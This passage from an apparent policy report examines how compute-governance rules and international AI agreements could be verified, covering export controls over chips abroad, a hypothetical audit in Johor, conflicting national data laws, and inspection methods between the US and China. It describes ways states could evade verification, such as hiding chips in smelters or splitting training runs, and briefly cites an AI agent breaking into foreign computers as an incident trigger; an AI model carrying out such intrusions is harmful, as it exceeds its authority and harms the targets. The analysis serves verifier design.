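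U.S. states have much less freedom to act in foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A California limit on renting chips to Chinese companies would probably face the same objection.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

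The provider in Johor may own chips that have never been in the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a manufacturer in another country may build them into servers. The United States claims control over them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that come from a factory that depends on it. It applies to these chips because they use Nvidia's designs and TSMC makes them with American tools.

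A chip subject to the rule remains so after someone installs it in a foreign-made server, as the National Law Review explains. Foreign goods are normally exempt from US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of their value, usually no more than 25%. The November rule removes this exemption when the person moving the goods knows they will go to a data center for a restricted use. A seller that ships without a license must also warn the buyer that changing to such a use later would require BIS's permission.

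A state's power to make rules for a chip does not include the power to enter a building in another country to inspect it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A US inspector therefore needs Malaysia's consent to inspect the provider's chips in Johor, even with a US search warrant.

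BIS relies on its power to restrict trade. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents an inspection of a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which generally means suppliers need a license. According to Legal 500, BIS is also pursuing measures against countries that evade the November rule, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. Like the rule's own penalty, these threats matter mainly to providers that want more chips or countries that want more data centers.

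US authorities can more easily get information from a data center abroad if an American company owns it. A US court can order the parent company to produce records it controls, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 a US provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over stored data even if the server is abroad. The company might then have to choose between breaking US law and breaking the host country's law.

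### An audit in Johor

Suppose the provider in Johor is Malaysian-owned and wants another 2,000 H100s, for which it needs a US license. One of its customers is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. This customer rents 600 H100s, or about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the 12 million limit. BIS agrees to license the shipment if an independent American auditor can confirm the number. The auditor would have to deal with several countries' laws:

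| Record | Who holds it | Whose law mainly governs it | How the auditor could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale and shipping papers | Exporter or server maker | US export law, plus the law where the company is | BIS can demand them from companies within its reach |
| Chips and their signed location replies | Provider | US law for transfers, Malaysian law for entry to the site | Provider's consent, as a condition of the license |
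| Chip-import and power-use disclosures | Provider and Malaysian authorities | Malaysian law | Provider's copy, or a request to Malaysia |
| Rental contract and bill | Provider and customer | Malaysian law and the contract's confidentiality terms | Customer's consent, preferably written into the contract |
| Names in account and access logs | Provider and customer | Malaysian and Singaporean data protection law | A lawful ground for sending them abroad, or redaction |
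| Parent's internal ownership records | Chinese parent | Chinese law | Parent's consent and perhaps official approval |
| Training logs and model weights | Customer | Malaysian law for copies in Johor, Chinese law for copies in China | Customer's consent, a local court order or Chinese approval |
| Conversations with European users, if any | Customer | EU data protection law as well as local law | A lawful ground for the transfer, or removal of personal data |

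The auditor begins with the shipping papers and checks a random sample of the chips. The bill shows that the customer rents 600 of them, and power and network logs show that it uses no others. She finds the Singapore company's Chinese parent in public filings. This evidence all comes from the United States, Malaysia or Singapore, so she doesn't need any records from China to confirm that this customer is below the limit.

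Next year the customer wants 5,000 chips and claims the rule's exemption for recommender systems. To check the claim, the auditor needs the customer's code and logs, but she may not get them if the parent company keeps the only full copies in China. Without them, BIS can refuse the next license, but it can't find out what the chips computed.

If BIS suspected a crime, the Justice Department could ask Malaysia for evidence under a treaty the United States and Malaysia signed in 2006. The treaty covers criminal matters, so it cannot replace routine audits.

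### How other governments respond

#### China

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and asked for an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so security may not have been its only motive. The Chip Security Act was still a bill, introduced about twelve weeks earlier, but it had already given a foreign government a reason to question the product.

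China's Data Security Law limits what the auditor in Johor could obtain. Under Article 36, people and organizations in China may not give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Chinese companies must also pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. It is unclear whether a private auditor hired to satisfy BIS counts as a law-enforcement body, but a cautious company would ask for approval first.

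China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue for damages. If the provider cut off its Chinese-owned customer to satisfy BIS, the customer's parent might sue the provider in a Chinese court. This threat is serious only if the provider has assets or business in China.

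Beijing has already invoked this law over chips. In May 2025 BIS advised that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating US export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the measure could be breaking Chinese law. A multinational data-center company could therefore face US penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them.

#### Malaysia

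Malaysia is using its own laws to seek some of the same information as the United States. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

These records would help the auditor in Johor because they come from outside the contract between the provider and its customer. If the provider declared 10,000 H100s, its servers should draw about 12.5 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. A total of 25 megawatts would need an explanation. But the minister's statement did not give American officials a right to see the figures, so Malaysia would have to agree to share them. It might hesitate if BIS could use them to deny licenses to Malaysian companies.

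#### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can apply to a company in Johor if it offers services to people in Europe. Under Article 48, the company can send personal data abroad in response to a foreign court or agency's order only if the order is based on an international agreement or the company has another lawful ground for the transfer. Fines for violations can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

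Most chip records are not personal data, but the law still protects some of them. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. Such data could include a developer's trade secrets. An auditor can avoid much of the conflict by leaving the data in Europe and taking only chip-hours, compute totals and hashes. These records are enough to check a compute threshold, but not to investigate what a model told its users.

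European objections are also about economic power. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which said that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would help in "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing development abroad. A country with that concern is unlikely to accept audits that only the United States controls.

### Whether one country's audit could count in another

If every government sent its own auditor, the provider in Johor might have to show the same chips to American, Malaysian and European teams. Mutual recognition would let one audit serve several authorities. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a limited form of this. Testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may assess high-risk AI systems for the European market. The article doesn't cover audits of frontier developers.

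Authorities would first have to agree on what an audit measures. Heron took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by the EU's counting method but may have taken only 9.5 × 10^25 by California's. An auditor who certified only that Heron was below California's threshold would tell the European Commission very little. If she reported the compute for each stage of training, both authorities could apply their own rules to her figures. The same approach would help with other terms:

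| Term | How existing rules differ | What a shared audit should record |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The EU counts private synthetic data, while California's law doesn't mention it | Compute for each stage, including number formats |
| New model | The EU uses a one-third compute test for changes by other companies, while New York asks whether a change is substantial | Fingerprint of each version and the model it came from |
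| Owner | BIS looks for the ultimate parent, while New York asks private companies for holders of at least 5% | Full chain of owners, with their shares and voting rights |
| Independent auditor | California restricts certain past jobs, while the FRONTIER Act would bar shared financial interests | Who paid, and the auditor's past and present ties to the company |

Financial auditing offers a precedent involving China and the United States. For years, Chinese authorities cited secrecy and sovereignty in refusing to let American inspectors examine the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which trading in those companies' shares would be banned if inspectors were still denied access. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing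 the work of two audit firms, and their board announced in December that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

The Americans inspected the companies' auditors instead of repeating their audits, an approach that took far fewer people and exposed fewer business secrets. BIS could do the same with Malaysian auditors, using chip licenses as leverage instead of stock listings. The comparison is less encouraging for frontier models, because China might consider a training log much more sensitive than a company's accounts. Chinese companies also wanted American investors, while a Chinese developer with enough domestic chips would have little reason to cooperate.

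In aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires countries to accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an agreed minimum. The United States also checks whether foreign regulators do their jobs. In November 2019 it downgraded Malaysia's aviation authority, which stopped Malaysian airlines from adding flights to the United States. It restored the rating in October 2022 after the authority made improvements.

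Recognition can also break down between close partners. European regulators had largely relied on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, but after two crashes killed 346 people, they did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An agreement on AI audits would also need to let each authority repeat tests and withdraw recognition from a failing auditor. But aviation regulators have detailed technical standards and a long record of accidents to learn from, while nobody has comparable standards for deciding whether Heron is safe.

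Chip counts would be a more realistic place to start. Under the November rule, sellers are expected to obtain evidence of how a data center checks its customers, and BIS could announce that it would accept a report from a Malaysian auditor whose work it had inspected. The auditor would confirm the number of chips, each restricted company's share and who owned the customers. BIS could ask a second auditor to repeat a random sample of these audits. The customers' names could stay with the Malaysian auditor unless BIS had a specific reason to ask for them.

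## Verification between rival states

An auditor in Johor can turn to Malaysia's courts, and a provider that lies to her may lose its supply of chips. A state that agrees to limit its own AI projects is much harder to check. Suppose the United States and China agreed that any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must pass safety tests before mass release. An American inspector in China would depend on the Chinese government for her visa, her access to the data center and the staff who answer her questions. If the data center used Huawei chips, the government could also order Huawei to sign firmware that falsified their logs. A Chinese inspector in Texas would have similar worries about American intelligence agencies.

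Rival governments would not let each other see their models. A domestic auditor can read a developer's training logs under a duty of secrecy, but a foreign inspector works for the government that would gain most from copying them.

### The four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues designed their framework for this situation, drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Each state would first declare its large groups of chips and what it had used them for. The other state, or an international body, would then have to verify four claims:

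| Claim | How a state could break the rule |
|---|---|
| The declared work took place as described | It submits the log of a smaller training run |
| The declared work followed the rules | It honestly declares a model that skipped a required test, and hopes nobody notices |
| Known data centers did no other large-scale work | It trains a second model on chips that it reported as idle |
| No hidden data centers or large scattered groups of chips exist | It trains the model at a site that it never declared |

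If all four claims are true, a state can commit a large violation only by splitting it into parts. For example, it could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of secret training in a known data center and another 6 × 10^25 in a hidden one, for a total above the limit of 10^26. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting each check to catch anything above half the limit.

To protect secrets, the two states could run the tests on a small group of computers that both guard. The computers would take in the model and the test questions and output only "pass" or "fail". An inspector who ran 1,000 such tests would learn at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential testing in a small pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But those partners wanted the pilot to work, so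 it doesn't show that the method would withstand a hostile government.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. Each could in principle verify all four claims on its own.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record their own work | The inspected state may control the manufacturer |
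| Network taps | Devices copy or hash the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Physical readings, combined with re-running some of the declared work | The tests for forged work are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
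| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

The three layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, because they need no new technology and have precedents in other fields. A state could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but nobody has built most of these systems and tested them against attack. If the United States and China signed an agreement next month, they would therefore have to rely mainly on people to verify it.

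#### Whistleblowers and interviews

The chance that someone reports a secret project rises with the number of people who know about it, by the same formula as for random checks of a training log. If 300 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the verifier has a 95% chance of hearing about it that year. If only 30 people know, the chance falls to 26%. A government could keep the number low by telling most technicians nothing about what the chips compute. To counter this, the verifier could let employees confidentially check whether their workplace is on the list of declared sites. A technician who doesn't know what the chips are training could still discover that the data center is undeclared.

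The formula overstates the chance that someone will report a violation, because people's decisions aren't independent. A government can pick loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. With that many staff, the formula makes a report almost certain within the first year, even if each person has only a 0.1% yearly chance of reporting. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

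Interviews don't require anyone to volunteer. An inspector can ask ten engineers separately what their cluster did in March and compare their answers with the declared log. Honest engineers will disagree on some details, so she would look for contradictions that poor memory can't explain. A state can interfere with interviews, as happened in Iraq. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and even abroad, but many were reluctant to speak without a witness. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

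#### How much the layers add to each other

Three independent verification layers that each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation would together expose it 87.5% of the time. But if one weakness defeats all three, the chance can fall to zero. A security service that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach employees before interviews. The taps and the sensors also share a weakness, because both need trusted computers to analyze their data. The most useful combination would therefore pair a layer based on people with a technical one, since a state would need very different methods to defeat each.

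### A plan that starts with the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written in 2024 and published online in 2025, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider three example verification goals. The first is to find the chips. The second is to rule out the sites that can't support a large training run and check that the remaining sites aren't doing one. The third is to confirm that a state's safety tests are authentic.

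States would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they allowed the visits. Later, chips with well-protected keys could report their locations, which would reduce the need for visits and reveal only roughly where each chip was.

The plan by Baker and colleagues covers much of the same ground, but they want a system that can check many kinds of rules, including limits on training data or military use, while exposing as few secrets as possible. Scher and Thiergart focus on a compute limit and are more willing to give up secrecy for speed. They write that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, which explains how they can say that verification of many agreements is possible "even if it is needed very soon" while also finding that most of the methods need years of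 research.

This is a fair answer to the technical problem, but it makes the political one harder. The report assumes that governments strongly want an agreement, but a government that won't let foreigners near its models is unlikely to let them live next to its data centers. Inspectors who only count chips and watch the doors would be easier to accept than inspectors who read code, but they could only check the number of chips a state had declared, not what the chips were doing.

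The two reports also differ on whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect both to work well for many goals, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The Soviet case supports the more cautious view, at least for a state that can control who leaves the country.

### How to look for hidden chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. Chips come from a small number of suppliers, while a secret data center may look like any other industrial building. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification because the images are less robust.

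#### Power, heat and satellite images

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 41 megawatts. China uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so the run would add less than one part in 25,000 to the country's average demand, too little to show up in national statistics. Inspectors would need readings from individual sites, but the state being inspected usually controls the power company.

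Chips that draw 41 megawatts turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which satellites can detect with infrared cameras. But a state could hide the heat by putting the chips somewhere already hot, such as an aluminum smelter. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts, so the chips would add only about 5%. The state could also put the chips underground and cool them with river water. This would take about one cubic meter of water a second if the water warms by 10°C.

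Satellite images work better for sites built in the open, where power lines, transformers and cooling equipment are visible. An analyst can use the images to choose which buildings to visit. According to Ansari, infrared images and power readings for a whole site are usable today only for coarse detection.

#### Supply records

A verifier could also compare the number of chips a country has received with the number it has declared. Suppose a country should have one million H100s, but the sales records are accurate only to within 5%. As many as 50,000 chips could be missing unnoticed, which is more than the 32,500 needed for the 90-day run. If the state let the run take a year, it would need only about 8,000 chips, so the records would have to be accurate to within 0.8%.

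That level of accuracy is hard to reach because manufacturers sold millions of AI chips before anyone proposed a registry, and smugglers may have taken 140,000 to China in 2024 alone. A state could also report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. To prevent this, an agreement could require owners to hand over failed chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

Chips made outside the US supply chain are a larger problem because the United States has no sales records for them. China is building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a license, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Even if he is right, less advanced chips can do the same work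 in larger numbers, and every Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia one makes US sales records less useful.

Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories. Counting the silicon wafers that go in would not be enough, because many of the chips on a wafer don't work. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers a month with space for 60 AI chips on each. It makes 18,000 working chips a month if 30% of them work, and 30,000 if 50% do. A state that reported 30% when the true figure was 50% could hide 12,000 chips a month. Inspectors could prevent this by counting finished chips where the factory tests and packages them. They could also count the high-speed memory that each AI chip needs, which comes from only a few companies.

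#### Intelligence

A government can collect intelligence without the other side's permission, and such intelligence has uncovered hidden nuclear sites. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed an underground enrichment plant near the Iranian city of Qom. An Iranian opposition group had revealed another at Natanz in 2002.

Other countries may not believe intelligence that a state has broken the agreement, especially if the accuser won't say where it came from. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, but inspectors never found the stockpiles. An intelligence report about a hidden data center would be more persuasive if the agreement let inspectors visit the site at short notice.

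### Training across many sites

A state could scatter its chips across many small data centers instead of hiding them in one. This is difficult because the sites usually have to exchange corrections to the model's weights after every training step. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of its changes.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using computers on three continents. It reduced the data exchanged between sites about 400-fold by sharing results only once every 100 steps and using a quarter as many bits for each number. In March 2026, a group of developers released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training run was probably the largest of its kind documented by then.

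| Training run | How the chips were connected | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet, across three continents | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet, between separate participants | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | Google's own network, between several data centers | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Mainly one very large site | 5 × 10^26 |

The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter per token, and the other two are Epoch AI estimates. Training Covenant-72B took about 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP and roughly 0.1% of the compute used for Grok 4. If training over the internet were a state's only option, scattered training would not yet come close to a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

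However, a state has more in common with Google than with volunteers on the internet. It could place 3,250 H100s at each of ten sites and connect them with its own optical fiber. Each site would draw about 4 megawatts, which is easy to hide in a factory or a university. Google used a fast private network to split a very large training run, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, between data centers, although it used a few large ones rather than many small ones.

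Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Even that threshold would miss 32,500 chips split across ten sites with fewer than 5,000 each. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster, so their rule would cover the ten sites together, but the verifier would still have to find them. Tracking chips from the factory helps because 32,500 missing chips would be equally suspicious however many sites held them.

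### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Many proposals borrow from nuclear treaties. Ansari describes one that would create an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with an agreement on secure chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors could monitor chips with much the same basic procedure they use for nuclear material. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to make sure it stays where it should.

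The IAEA also learned that checking declarations is not enough. Before 1991 its inspectors focused on declared material, while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need such powers from the start.

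Other parts of the comparison are much weaker:

- Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% of the uranium isotope that weapons need, while weapons use about 90%, so an inspector can tell the two apart. The same AI chip can train a medical model in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon.
- Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect years later by wiping a surface. A chip that trained a forbidden model last year carries no trace of it unless it kept a record.
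- If someone steals plutonium, the remaining stock is smaller. If someone copies a model's weights, the original file is unchanged.
- The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. The compute needed for a dangerous ability falls every year.

Late detection is especially harmful with AI because model weights can be copied. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant may have months before it produces enough material for a bomb, but if they find a secret data center a week after training ends, the weights may already have been copied elsewhere. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore need to detect violations during the training run, which might last 90 days or less.

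Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defenses before others have the same abilities. They don't expect it to keep those abilities out of reach forever. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production, at a high economic cost.

Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison for AI verification between rivals than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts the five recognized nuclear powers from most mandatory inspections. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted missiles and warheads without seeing how the warheads worked, much as an AI inspector might count chips without seeing the models. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear bases were, although that information could have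 helped an attacker. Baker and colleagues cite this to show that rivals can share the locations of important sites.

New START also shows how easily such arrangements fail. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. On November 19 the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, but their statement set no timetable for binding negotiations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

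### When the evidence is unclear

Most of these methods raise suspicion more often than they provide proof. For example, a building may use more power than its declared work needs, or an engineer's account may not match the log. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond gradually, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site and demanding more intrusive checks there. If doubts remained, the verifier could impose a partial penalty or ask the state to pause the chips.

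If each of these steps took a month, a 90-day training run would be over before anyone asked for a pause. The agreement would have to set short deadlines, perhaps a few days for an explanation, and treat a missed deadline as a breach.

The verifier must also work out who is responsible. A company might break the agreement without its government's knowledge, or the government might use the company as cover. Baker and colleagues would require governments and cloud providers to report violations on their own territory or equipment. A government that failed to report a large secret run would then look complicit. That suspicion is reasonable for a site with tens of thousands of chips, but a government could honestly miss a small site.

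No court can fine a major power for violating the agreement, so the other state's options are mostly political. It could impose sanctions, restrict exports or stop following the agreement too. Leaving the agreement is the easiest threat to carry out, but it would also free the violator from inspection.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to inspect each other. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Later that week, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

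ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official American and Chinese texts that are nearly identical except for the name of the two countries' dialogue on AI. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but inspectors verifying an agreement would need both governments to define precisely which models and chips it covered.

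The incident channel would depend on what each government chose to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The United States has no federal rule requiring companies to report incidents, though New York's law will require it from January. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

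The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help with verification later, because two states can't check each other's tests until they agree on what a good test is. China's account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but it isn't clear whether a separate round of the dialogue took place that month.

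After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an inspector who can count chips in a data center can't sit in a command post during a war to see whether an officer considered the computer's advice or just approved it.

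Chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* pointed out that China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips. That is a bad sign for verification, since both main research proposals depend on each side knowing how many chips the other has. China has little reason to disclose its stock to a government that is trying to limit it.

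Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it less willing to accept limits.

Governments could still prepare for an agreement they don't yet want. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls for work on verification tools, and Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the proposed systems, none of which requires a treaty. The United States could install taps and sensors in one of its own data centers and pay experts to hide a training run there. China could do the same, and the two governments could compare results through the dialogue without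 revealing anything about their best models. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
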